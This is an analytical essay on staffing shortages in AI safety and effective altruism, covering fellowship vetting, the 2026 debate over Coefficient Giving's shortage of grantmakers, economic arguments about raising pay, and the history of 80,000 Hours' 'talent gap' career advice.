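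A fellowship provides both vetting and training. For about three months, a mentor teaches the fellow to do research and watches how she does it. An employer who could never have spared anyone to supervise her then gets the mentor's opinion of her, and she may also need less help by that point. The employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 valued such opinions highly.

But teaching can get in the way of assessment. The interviewees complained that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Good mentors supervise beginners closely to train them, which partly hides how well the beginners work independently, the quality employers most want to know about. A programme could leave fellows to work alone for the last few weeks, but it would then teach them less.

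In 2021, EA person returned to the subject and wanted funders, too, to combine assessment with guidance. The Meta Fund had given no reasons when it rejected a project that EA person had thought had a 20% chance of approval. Since EA person already considered rejection 80% likely, the "no" conveyed only about 0.3 bits of information (−log₂(0.8)), compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. By contrast, one backer of an earlier project had talked to EA person for about an hour each month and eventually stopped paying, which helped EA person decide to close that project.

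An EA person proposed that funders adopt this arrangement generally, with a generous first grant for a short period and a conversation before each renewal. They could then fund more strangers after less investigation. But a grantmaker with 50 such grantees would spend 600 hours a year on monthly calls, about a third of her working time.

### Work trials and mentors' evaluations

Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted to watch candidates for longer than three months before deciding. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would produce little research but would quickly show whether somebody could work well in a particular organisation. MATS reports that such trials could screen four to five times as many candidates. Only three four-week trials fit into a twelve-week fellowship, so to reach that number, mentors would presumably also have to spend less time each week on each person.

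Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on whom employers are missing. If they overlook many able people with ordinary-looking applications, many short trials should find some of them. If they lack independent researchers, four weeks will be even less adequate than three months, and the trials may mostly pick out people who follow instructions well. Short trials take less of candidates' time than the three months Open Philanthropy wanted in 2018, but a month is still a long time for someone who already has a job.

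Standard evaluations by mentors would take less work, because the mentors have already observed the fellows. One interviewee complained that ordinary academic references are nearly useless to employers, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Under the proposal, each fellow would leave with a structured assessment of their research taste, speed, communication and independence, written by a researcher whose standards employers know.

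Suppose that one candidate in ten is suitable, and that a mentor recommends 80% of the suitable candidates and 20% of the others. Out of 100 candidates, she recommends 8 who are suitable and 18 who are not, so her recommendation raises the chance that a candidate is suitable from 10% to 31%. If a second, equally accurate mentor independently agrees, the chance rises to 64%. The accuracy figures are invented, but programmes could measure the real ones by comparing old evaluations with how fellows later performed at work. They would need to, because mentors like to see their fellows hired and may score them generously.

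Commenters have also suggested ways to test future grantmakers. One proposed in 2019 that 100 donors each put $10,000 into one of ten lotteries, but became somewhat less enthusiastic after another reply. Each of the ten winners would have $100,000 to give away and would gain experience in deciding how. In 2026 Peter Slattery, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, suggested that beginners start with very small grants or part-time work and get larger budgets if they do well. It may take years to learn whether a grant did any good, so funders would at first have to judge beginners by their reasoning.

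Slattery also wanted funders to recruit people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting may soon need fewer people, however. One expert whose comments Chen collected in autumn 2026 thought AI systems were already superhuman at it.

### The shortage of grantmakers in 2026

The argument resumed in 2026, this time about AI safety. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) described his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, which he had just left for a smaller funder. He had regularly seen proposals rejected or left waiting even though they were plausibly good enough to fund, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. He estimated that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers, the figure Zurek cites, but he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers, he put the number at 70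 to 90.

Hazell thought the money was growing considerably faster than the number of people who could assess how to spend it. By his rough count, Coefficient Giving's programme staff for global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, had grown by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 26 to 36% a year. Its commitments to AI safety work rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that funders also expected far more money to come, since the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI might bring philanthropy as a whole some $40 billion a year.

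In May, Muehlhauser then appealed for applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

A grantmaker adds much less value than the sum she moves, because most of the money would otherwise be spent later or by a colleague. If she moves $30 million that would have waited a year, and the delay would have cut its value by 20%, she adds about $6 million, minus her salary and her manager's time. That is still a great deal for one employee. She would add more if the backlog lasted several years, and less if colleagues would have made some of the same grants.

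Muehlhauser added that when a strong candidate declined an offer, Coefficient Giving often ended up with one fewer grantmaker, and that it routinely hired fewer people than planned. Robi Rahman asked why it did not hire the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes did, but that too few applicants met its standard, which it kept high partly because managers' time was scarce too. Several readers were unconvinced. Rahman thought Coefficient Giving should hire more managers, and a commenter called VeryJerry thought it should accept slightly weaker grantmakers.

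If money loses 20% of its value by being granted a year later, a runner-up is worth hiring as long as her grants do more than 80% as much good per dollar as the grants that would otherwise be made a year later. She would have to do a little better than that to justify her manager's time. This rule assumes that bad grants only waste money, but some do harm. Ebenezer Dukakis thought Coefficient Giving's own grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight. Muehlhauser didn't estimate how much worse the runners-up were, so we can't tell whether his bar was too high.

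Hazell gave a further reason for caution in the comments on his own article. A manager can check a researcher's work before it goes out, but a grantmaker's judgement is harder to review quickly, and mistakes have worse consequences. Funders are therefore slow to hire grantmakers and to let them work alone. Hazell thought this caution was reasonable, but that Coefficient Giving had probably still hired too slowly.

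### Did too few people apply?

Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because it had too few applications, but the round received more than 1,500 in total, according to a rejection e-mail that a commenter posted in June. The jobs included senior generalist roles and probably some in biosecurity grantmaking, and nobody has published how many people applied before the extension. Even so, Coefficient Giving almost certainly lacked strong applications rather than applications overall. According to the e-mail, the successful candidates already knew AI safety, biosecurity or a similar field, proposed good projects to fund, and reasoned and wrote clearly in a short assignment.

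A commenter called AnonSoothsayer suspected that Coefficient Giving had extended the deadline only to make its acceptance rate look more impressive. There is no evidence for that, but others shared the frustration. In April, Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, had asked Hazell why charities short of grantmakers did not hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell replied that many such people applied, and that charities were shorter of people with perhaps six or more years' experience who could manage others and build teams. In May, under Muehlhauser's post, Alexander asked funders to say in their advertisements that they needed experienced people. Otherwise, he wrote, thousands of very smart people put a lot of effort into applying and then learn that the advertisement was not meant for them. He had largely stopped urging friends to answer such appeals.

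Muehlhauser did not fully agree with Hazell's answer. He named four colleagues, including Hazell, whom his team had hired early in their careers, and said that all four had moved large sums and contributed to strategy within 18 months. Hazell replied that grantmakers need not be senior, but that many bright, well-meaning applicants lack other necessary qualities listed in his article, such as the ability to notice what nobody is working on and to judge whether a particular team will succeed. Jenna Parr later said that all four of Muehlhauser's examples had attended Harvard or Oxford. If so, the examples are evidence that recent graduates can do the job, but not that Coefficient Giving can recognise good candidates from less famous universities.

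### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether the field needed more grantmakers. He extrapolated McAleese's figures to about 1,400 AI safety workers in 2026 and put the number of grantmakers at 50, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, that is about three grants each. He expected a grantmaker to handle far more, especially since many grants are renewals. Many of the 1,400 also need no grant because they work for companies or governments.

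A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied to Muehlhauser's post that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one. In cb's view, it would be more informative to count the people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Renewals also take time, cb added, because grantmakers comment on plans, help with important hires and push grantees to be more ambitious. One of cb's colleagues had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of pressing information security problems, and Heron then set up new programmes to address them.

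Abramovitch did not find this very convincing. He argued that if the ratio were one to one, everybody would agree that some grantmakers should do direct work instead. And if funders had more money than good projects, that could equally mean that grantmakers should start the projects themselves. Another reader, David T, thought 28 was low compared with other fields. He mentioned space technology, where assessors read 75-page specialist applications, and subsidy programmes that fund fewer than 5% of applicants. He asked how often AI safety funders used part-time outside reviewers, the standard way of getting through more applications.

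The figure of 28 leaves out everyone the grantmaker turns down. If she funds one proposal in 20, she has to assess 60 to make three grants, and the 57 she rejects aren't reflected in the number of people employed. At the Meta Fund's rate of one in four, she would assess only 12. Neither Muehlhauser nor "cb" gave Coefficient Giving's rate, so we can't tell from Abramovitch's ratio whether its grantmakers have too much to do.

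### Why known organisations still lacked money

Scott Alexander raised an objection that is harder for Muehlhauser to answer. He could immediately name five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including Alexander, to investigate such groups for a month or two and direct millions of dollars to them. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

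Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave four reasons why a good one might still need money:

- It may want a wider range of funders, and money from anyone else is harder to find than money from Coefficient Giving.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving expects from its other grants.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient Giving cannot investigate every grantee again every few months.
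- It is waiting for a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody is free to look at the case.

Only the last two are shortages of vetting capacity. Hiring more grantmakers would not directly address the first, and the second would still be a reason to refuse funding even if Coefficient Giving had spare staff. Julia Wise added that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year, so they are poor evidence that good organisations go unnoticed, though some may have received less than they could use.

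Muehlhauser also said that the new staff on his team would spend most of their time identifying things the field lacked, outlining organisations to provide them, and finding founders. As far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made nearly all its grants in response to applications, which takes much less time and knowledge.

Larks suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each group. A small donor would want to know if a group was only waiting in a queue. Participants in the 2019 discussion had considered a similar idea, a common application that all funders could read. Some funders feared that others would then support projects that they themselves had rejected for good reason. A commenter who was trying to set up such a system thought this overrated funders' judgment, since experienced venture capitalists regularly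 turn down companies that later become worth billions.

### Faster grants and new founders

Buhl asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient Giving did not investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. By September it was doing both. It had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it agreed to give him $10 million for an institute. In August alone it committed $352 million to AI safety. It still said staff time was the main thing keeping it from doing more.

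A funder can spend more by making larger grants, without assessing many more newcomers. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million in this area date from 2026. Four of its grants come to over $300 million: Tsimerman's, $160 million for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI. It had already funded two of these recipients for years. Large grants also save administration, which gives a busy funder another reason to prefer a few large recipients to many small, unfamiliar ones. Jay K, replying to another of Muehlhauser's readers, wrote that legal risk and running costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size.

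Jay K was answering Aaron Scher, who had asked when a funder should conclude that it lacks grantmakers. If there are many strong applicants and little money, a few grantmakers may be enough to choose between them. If there is plenty of both, a funder can accept most applicants, though it may want more staff to catch harmful projects. If both are scarce, grantmakers might do better to raise money or do direct work. Scher believed that AI safety in 2026 had plenty of money and few strong applicants, so extra grantmakers would be useful only if they could create good projects by finding founders. He expected this to be very hard and wanted evidence of past success before recommending the job.

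The public evidence is thin. Muehlhauser wrote that his team had found several successful founders outside its own networks, and Hazell wrote that many of the best examples were too sensitive to publish. Hazell also quoted the chief executive of Coefficient Giving on MATS, which students began as a side project and which received its first $250,000 in 2019. MATS is a good argument for taking chances on unproven people, but the students were already running their project, and the chief executive chose the example because it had succeeded. In September Coefficient Giving began *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. If few capable founders come forward, the field is short of founders, and more assessors will help only to the extent that they can persuade suitable people to become founders.

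### How far capacity depends on senior people

Training capacity is limited largely by the shortage of senior people, who supervise most newcomers. Kulveit would have explained the lack of vetting capacity the same way, and Muehlhauser needs experienced managers before he can hire many more graduates, which supports that explanation. If a funder trains ten new grantmakers but sends all their difficult cases to one expert, the training mainly makes those cases wait longer.

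Vetting capacity is still partly a separate problem. Coefficient Giving took months to raise the number of grants each person could handle, by removing approvals and shortening investigations, whereas turning a newcomer into a senior researcher takes years. Muehlhauser says some recent graduates were assessing grants usefully in under 18 months. Shared evaluations and outside reviewers would also let the field assess more people with the experts it already has. Doubling the number of experts would help less if ten employers kept assessing the same applicants separately, or if funders didn't share their reasons for rejections.

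## Why not raise pay?

If an employer has money but cannot hire enough people with a scarce skill, it should raise its offer until enough of them accept. On this view, an employer that cannot afford to do so is short of money, not talent. The economist Dean Baker calls it "nonsense" to say that higher wages are pointless because workers with the right skills don't exist. He argues that people with almost any skill exist somewhere, though they may already work for somebody else.

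Employers in every field complain that they can't find people. Kellogg Insight's *When You're Stuck on "Help Wanted"* (2026) cites a January 2026 survey in which 88% of small American businesses that were trying to hire reported few or no qualified applicants. The complaint alone is therefore weak evidence that AI safety is unusual.

### What economists mean by a shortage

*Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959), a study of American engineers and scientists, gave an influential definition of a shortage. According to *Occupational Labor Shortages* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013), the study defined a shortage as unfilled vacancies at the salaries that employers already pay for other jobs of the same type and quality. By this definition, a nonprofit that attracts nobody because it offers half the going rate does not have a shortage.

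A real shortage can last for years even while employers keep raising pay, as Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, had shown. He assumed that demand for workers grows steadily and that pay rises in proportion to the number of unfilled posts. For a single occupation, let e be the number of posts that employers add each year and k the yearly pay rise for each unfilled post. Let r be the number of vacancies that each extra dollar of pay closes, either by attracting a worker or by persuading an employer to drop the post. The number of unfilled posts then climbs towards

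unfilled posts = e ÷ (k × r),

while pay ends up rising by e ÷ r every year.

Suppose employers add 50 posts a year and raise pay by $200 a year for each unfilled post, and every $10,000 rise closes 50 vacancies. The number of unfilled posts settles at 50, and pay goes up by $10,000 a year. If employers reacted twice as fast, only 25 posts would be empty. If each rise closed half as many vacancies, 100 posts would be empty, although pay would be climbing by $20,000 a year. (These numbers are invented.)

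AI safety may fit this pattern. 80,000 Hours partly attributed the shortages it saw in 2018 to large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, that had entered its priority fields since 2014. Their money suddenly raised demand for people in certain jobs, and the supply of qualified people could not grow as fast. The rapid growth in AI safety grants since 2024 could be having the same effect. If so, pay for the hard-to-fill jobs should be rising quickly. Issues in Science and Technology's *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?* calls wage growth the most direct measure of a mismatch between supply and demand, and says discussions of scientists and engineers often ignore it. People arguing about AI safety have likewise relied mostly on vacancies, application counts and managers' impressions.

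Higher pay can also end a shortage by reducing the number of people employers want to hire. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow et al., 2013) gives industry representatives' account of a shortage of American pharmacists, which began when grocery stores opened pharmacies and existing pharmacies extended their hours. Pay rose and posts became harder to fill, and employers then wanted fewer pharmacists. Similarly, an AI safety group that drops a research post because it costs too much removes the vacancy without getting the research done.

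People also say "shortage" when they mean that society would be better off with more of some kind of worker. Arrow and Capron answered that such people were worried about "a shortage of demand", since employers were not offering the extra jobs. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, distinguish five meanings of the word and argue that only unmet market demand corrects itself. Employers competing for too few people raise pay, which attracts students to the field. Students have no such incentive when a country needs more scientists but employers aren't trying to hire them. The claim in the 2025 exchange that the world's problems are talent-constrained whether or not anyone is hiring describes a shortage of demand, which higher pay for existing posts would hardly reduce.

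### Do better offers attract people?

*Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a 2022 post, puts this objection to AI safety groups. Effective altruism reportedly had $46 billion at the time, and the post argues that the movement's institutions should raise salaries until enough qualified people apply. It reproduces an argument from the comments on Scott Alexander's blog, in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting advanced AI, insisted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a "massive pile of funding" and badly wanted more useful research.

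Kokotajlo thought that money buys work easily when the results are simple to measure. But somebody has to read a research report, check its facts and decide whether it matters, which can take much of the time the employer hoped to save. Daniel Kirmani suggested examining a random sample of the work and paying people according to its quality. That would reduce the checking, but the institute would still need experts to do it.

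Kokotajlo also doubted that pay motivated many researchers. If a six-figure salary were enough, he asked, why had nobody who thought AI risk was science fiction produced a useful proof and asked for a job? Another commenter, David Piepgrass, said he had not known that anyone was offering six figures and might have signed up.

Others pointed to how the institute recruited. Its advertisement told would-be research fellows to attend a workshop before applying, but the latest workshop one commenter could find was from 2018. The commenter proposed hiring a search firm, at perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 per recruit. Kokotajlo had heard that Open Philanthropy once tried recruiting more widely and failed, but he didn't know the details and said the whole problem puzzled him. Because the institute had made the job so hard for outsiders to find and apply for, its experience shows little about how researchers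 respond to high pay.

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, faced the same question in 2013. Its *We can't (simply) buy capacity* explains why it could not quickly get more research done, even though it had enough money to hire more researchers. Senior staff had to train and evaluate each recruit before relying on her work, so hiring often reduced the organisation's output at first. Finding someone and getting her started could take 6 to 12 months or longer. Interviews and résumés did not predict performance well, and some of GiveWell's best employees had looked borderline on paper.

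Money worked better when GiveWell needed bookkeeping and simple web development, because it could describe exactly what it needed and tell from a candidate's record whether they could do it. This fits Zurek's observation that AI safety employers can usually find finance and legal staff outside the field. Research direction is at the other extreme, because employers struggle both to define the skill and to recognise it in candidates.

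GiveWell also distinguished money in the bank from income it could count on. It based its hiring on the money it expected to have over the next several years, because it hoped new staff would stay that long. An employer with large reserves but uncertain future income may therefore still lack the money to hire.

80,000 Hours asked about pay in its 2017 survey and published 16 anonymous replies from various effective altruist organisations. One respondent guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10% and make existing staff perhaps 5 to 10% more productive. Suppose a group employed 20 people on $100,000 each and hired five people a year. The rise would cost $1 million a year for existing staff alone. The group would gain one extra hire every two years, and the higher productivity would be equivalent to one or two more staff. At the old salaries, $1 million a year would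 pay for ten more people, if the group could find them.

The other respondents disagreed about whether money would help. One said that qualified people "just don't really exist", and another that the hard part was coming to trust and train people who could eventually do the work. Several would have raised pay, hired a recruiter or rewarded referrals. Answering a separate question, one respondent described failing to find a marketing specialist because everyone good enough cost more than the organisation could pay. That organisation was short of money, as the economists' objection predicts.

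### What fairness adds to the cost

Five of the 16 replies mentioned existing staff, who might resent a better-paid newcomer or need a rise themselves. The employers might not have raised this unprompted, because the question gave "increasing costs for existing employees" as an example of a side effect. But raising existing staff's pay can make hiring much more expensive. Suppose ten staff earn S each and an eleventh will come only for 1.1S. If the employer raises everyone to match, its pay bill goes from 10S to 11 × 1.1S = 12.1S, so the new person costs 2.1S, of which S goes to her colleagues.

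Economists have a general version of this calculation for an employer that must raise pay to attract each extra worker and must pay all its workers the same. Barnow and colleagues explain that such an employer stops hiring when the next person would cost more than she adds. If the eleventh person is worth 1.8S, the employer leaves the post empty, although it would hire her at S. The employer may call this a shortage, but textbook economists regard it as "more apparent than real" because the employer has chosen not to pay what another worker costs.

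The extra cost per hire also falls if the rise attracts more than one person. With five new staff at 1.1S, the pay bill becomes 15 × 1.1S = 16.5S, and each newcomer adds an average of 1.3S. An employer can sometimes avoid the general rise by paying a signing bonus, or by putting a scarce job such as security engineering on a separate pay scale. Fairness can justify the higher cost of hiring, but a donor who thinks the eleventh person is worth 2.1S can still pay it.

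Employers may also offer too little because they misjudge the going rate and are slow to correct the mistake. According to Kellogg Insight, Benjamin Friedrich, Michał Zator and Alison Zhao found this the most likely of several explanations they compared, using survey data on about 40,000 German businesses from 1993 to 2019. The other explanations included the fear that existing staff would demand rises and the difficulty of cutting pay later. Small firms and firms hiring outside their main business were especially prone to misjudging the rate. A nine-person AI safety group hiring its first head of operations is in much the same position, though the study did not cover such groups.

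### The pay of AI companies

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 a year for a head of preparedness to work on reducing harms from its systems (Rogelberg 2025). A hypothetical nonprofit with ten staff paid $150,000 each would need $555,000 a year to match that salary for one new hire. If it also raised everyone else to that level, its annual pay bill would rise by about $4.6 million, from $1.5 million to about $6.1 million. Some employers could not match the offer even with a donor's help. One respondent to the 2017 survey faced institutional limits on pay. Barnow and colleagues list wages set by an outside body, as in many public services, among the causes of lasting shortages.

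OpenAI filled the post in a little over five weeks. On 3 February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic, according to The Edge Singapore. The salary may have had little to do with the hire, because the post was senior and Scandinaro had other reasons to take it. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes him as warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and saying there was little time to prevent it.

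Even if he moved for the money, OpenAI filled one safety post by taking someone from another. The field gained a worker only if Anthropic replaced him with somebody from outside AI safety, though it might also have benefited if he could do more good at OpenAI. If employers mostly recruit from one another, higher offers raise the cost of existing staff without adding many new ones, and the employers that pay least are left with the vacancies.

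### Which problems higher pay can solve

Higher pay can reduce a shortage of applicants within weeks or months if people hear about the offer and low pay was keeping them away. It would do little for entry-level AI safety research, which already attracts far more applicants than it can take.

How quickly higher pay can fix a skills mismatch depends on how many people already have the skill. A good offer could bring in an experienced security engineer or chief of staff within months, including their notice period. If very few people have the skill, higher pay works mainly by persuading others to learn it, which can take years. Barnow and colleagues give the example of doctors, whose numbers cannot rise quickly even when the demand is obvious.

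Higher pay could only partly relieve a shortage of senior people. It could attract experienced managers from other fields and keep senior researchers from leaving nonprofits for AI companies. But it cannot quickly give junior researchers the judgement that takes years to develop, and when one safety group hires a senior person from another, the field has no more senior people than before.

If the limit is the capacity to vet and train people, paying newcomers more could make things worse. Higher pay would attract more applicants, including some who cared mainly about the salary, and the same few people would have to assess them. Spending the money on recruiters or supervisors would help more. Recruiters could be useful within months, though new supervisors may first need supervision themselves.

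### Can an employer lack both money and people?

80,000 Hours accepted in 2018 that easing a shortage of money can worsen a shortage of skills, because an employer that receives a large grant can usually afford more posts and must then find people to fill them. But several employers in the 2018 survey reported being short of neither, and 80,000 Hours argued that others could be short of both. Its example was an organisation that could expand a simple programme with little extra management, but only by hiring many expensive staff with a rare skill that is hard to test for.

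The fairness calculation gives a more ordinary example. Suppose the eleventh person would do work worth 3S and would accept a salary of 1.1S. If a donor gives the employer S, nobody accepts the job, and the money adds little. By Todd's definition, which compares a worker with one salary, the employer has a talent gap. But if the donor gives 2.1S, enough for her salary and matching raises for the other ten, the employer hires her and gains work worth 3S, so it was also short of money. If the only suitable person still needs three years of training, neither sum will fill the post this year.

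## Why did career advice contradict itself?

In November 2015, Todd urged readers of 80,000 Hours to move from "earning to give" into direct work. By early 2019, people who had taken that advice were warning one another that the jobs were extremely hard to get.

In its 2015 article, 80,000 Hours listed skills that leaders of effective altruist organisations wanted, including AI safety research, policy, operations, general research, media work and the ability to "generally get stuff done". Most able graduates could find one of their skills on that list. Todd wrote that each talent gap called for particular skills, so only a fraction of people could fill it. But this point came late in the article, as an objection to focusing on talent gaps, and was easy to miss.

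Circumstances also changed. In 2015, Todd reported that few people were interested in AI safety research. By 2018, 80,000 Hours had seen some jobs that were once hard to fill attract so many good applicants that employers could not choose between the best of them. Someone who read the 2015 article and spent three years preparing would have started applying around then.

### Twenty applications in a year

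*After one year of applying for EA jobs* is the best-known account of such a job search. The pseudonymous applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. Over 12 months they applied for 20 positions, mostly in research, grantmaking and effective altruism community building. Only a few involved AI, such as a project manager post with an AI governance group in Oxford. Seventeen applications ended without an offer, and the applicant withdrew from the other three.

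The hours listed for the 20 applications add up to 298, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The applicant thought the total might double if it included looking for vacancies and researching visas. The longest application took 50 hours and ended after a second work test. Two others took 32 hours each and ended after work trials. Employers paid for some of this time in four cases.

In the comments under the post, the applicant explained that they had believed organisations were very short of talent and that a job would be easy to get. They got this impression from attending several conferences, talking to dozens of people and reading most of 80,000 Hours' advice. Getting far in a few hiring rounds encouraged them to keep applying. They considered work on preventing pandemics, or a degree in machine learning, about as valuable as most of the 20 positions. But 80,000 Hours emailed them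 about jobs at effective altruist organisations and never about jobs in biosecurity, a large field in which they did not know where to start.

The applicant thought that with better information they would have chosen positions more carefully and looked into other careers sooner. They might also have applied for the same jobs with lower expectations, and felt less like a failure afterwards.

A commenter who applied in the same period was more successful. Open Philanthropy rejected the commenter after the same work test, but the research programme that the applicant had spent 50 hours applying to made the commenter an offer after 30 hours. The commenter had spent at least 100 hours on applications that year, plus more than $1,000 on a trip to San Francisco for career advice.

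### The correction

80,000 Hours published its clarification in November 2018, after the applicant had been searching for most of a year. The organization said that fields usually lack specific skills, not talent in general. The more specific the need, the harder it is to find someone who meets it. 80,000 Hours concluded that a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help, which is nearly the opposite of what the applicant had understood.

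80,000 Hours illustrated this with the acceptance rates mentioned earlier, normally 1 to 10% and still only 3 to 30% for an employer three times as keen to hire. These rates make the applicant's year look less surprising. If each of 20 applications has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of getting no offers is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 1% it is 82%, and even at 10% it is 12%. At 3%, it takes an average of 33 applications to get one offer. At the applicant's average of 15 hours each, that would be about 500 hours. (Real applications aren't independent, since someone who lacks a skill that one employer wants will often disappoint the next employer too.)

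The clarification advised people to test their suitability without committing much, keep a backup plan and probably not quit their jobs. It also suggested that employers publish how many people apply for each job. A commenter doubted that this would help, because a Walmart in Washington, D.C. reportedly accepted only about 2.6% of applicants. A candidate needs to know how good the best ten applicants are, and the total doesn't show that. The 2019 applicant still wanted employers to publish the number, along with how long they expected the process to take and how many people had received a "personal" invitation to apply.

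In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a notice to the top of its 2015 article, acknowledging that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion and warning that the page might mislead people who did not also read the clarification.

A writer who was about to join the staff of 80,000 Hours thought the clarification had come too late and helped less than the charity had hoped. The writer partly blamed the confusion on the charity's mixed audience. Many outsiders still thought effective altruism was all about earning to give, so 80,000 Hours kept stressing the need for direct work. Regular readers, who had never held that view, heard the message repeatedly and took it too far.

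In March 2019, *Unsolicited career advice* estimated that British universities produced about 2,000 committed effective altruist graduates a year, while a job board listed about ten interesting non-technical jobs in the country. If 10 to 20% of the graduates competed for those jobs, each graduate would have a 2.5 to 5% chance of getting one. The 2,000 figure is probably too high, because it assumes that 20 universities each had 300 interested students.

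### Applying when unsure

80,000 Hours admitted in 2018 that it didn't know whether to encourage more applications or fewer. Most applicants would be rejected, but it often saw people rule themselves out of jobs that would have suited them.

Since then, its staff have mostly defended encouraging people to apply. In the 2025 exchange under *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a staff member who had run five hiring rounds argued that people are bad at judging their own suitability, and that women and people from ethnic minorities are more likely to decide they are unsuitable. The staff member cared most about qualities such as judgement and organisation, which are harder to describe in an advertisement than experience in a particular role, so telling people to apply only if they felt confident might put off the best candidates. The job-seeker, herself a woman from an ethnic minority, replied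 that people may know best whether they are suitable, and that an employer should not second-guess them.

Some good candidates do rule themselves out. In *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating* (2025), LGlez, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, recalled that most of her job offers in the past couple of years were for jobs she had known about but had not planned to apply for until the employer contacted her. *Recovering from Rejection* describes how its writer almost gave up on finding such work after two rejections, then applied for seven or eight more jobs and got one at the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *On failing to get EA jobs*, from April 2024, someone who had not been accepted for any early-career role in AI safety reported being told that one employer could take only 20 of 600 applicants. By June, this person had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

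These stories don't show how common such mistakes are, since people who were right not to apply seldom write about it. But applying can be worthwhile even without a high chance of success. *Don’t think, just apply (usually)* points out that the early stages are usually short, and that a rejected applicant may gain skills from the work tests or be recommended for another job.

The argument against encouraging everyone to apply is that it burdens other people. In a 2026 discussion, one commenter argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would not be noticeably worse. We can check this using the assumptions from the earlier comparison of first and second choices, a normal distribution and a correlation of 0.5 between scores and performance. The top scorer among 100 applicants would on average perform 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.62 for the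 top scorer among 1,000. If the extra 900 applicants each spent two hours applying, they would spend 1,800 hours in total, about a year's work for one person. That time may be worth spending to fill an important post but not a routine one. The calculation also assumes that the missing 900 are a random sample. The employer would lose less if they were mostly unsuitable, and more if they were mostly good candidates who lacked confidence.

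More applications also make it easier to overlook a good candidate. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* gives a first-hand example. With 500 applications to read, the writer moved on whenever one did not attract attention quickly, despite being certain that some of the dull ones came from people who deserved an interview. Encouraging more people to apply may bring in a good candidate who would otherwise have stayed away, but leave reviewers less time to notice her.

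Applying despite doubts is therefore good advice if the field has a skills mismatch or a senior shortage. It suits someone who has managed teams for ten years and wonders whether that experience counts in AI safety. If the limit is vetting capacity, it is better to advise people to apply only when clearly qualified. This suits a recent graduate considering a generalist post that hundreds of similar people will apply for.

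The graduate could also apply freely but reconsider before each long test. Seven of the 2019 applicant's 20 applications took 15 hours or more each, and together took 206 of the 298 hours. Applying for fewer jobs would have saved little time unless it removed some of those seven. Stopping early isn't always possible, though. One of the seven was a grant application with a single 40-hour stage.

### When to train for AI safety

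Todd's 2015 article gave people a reason to start training for AI safety research immediately, because the skills took years to learn and few people were learning them. More recent advice is often to start outside AI safety. LGlez suggested that someone with a chance to build expertise in cybersecurity, or to improve as a manager, might do better to take it and wait for an opening in AI safety. She gave the example of people who had worked on unrelated areas of policy while following AI in their own time. When the release of GPT-4 in 2023 led governments to seek advice, few others knew about both policy and AI.

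Training now is right if the skill applicants lack is knowledge of AI safety itself. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* argues that this is the usual problem for experienced newcomers, who have the skills but not yet enough "context". Another five years in their old jobs would not help them. Training now also suits a technically strong beginner who gets a fellowship place. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, noted that many MATS fellows who were later hired had never done anything resembling safety research before the fellowship.

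The advice to gain experience elsewhere is right if the field has too few senior people and too little capacity to train others. It suits a graduate without a fellowship place who could learn management, operations or computer security at an employer with time to teach her.

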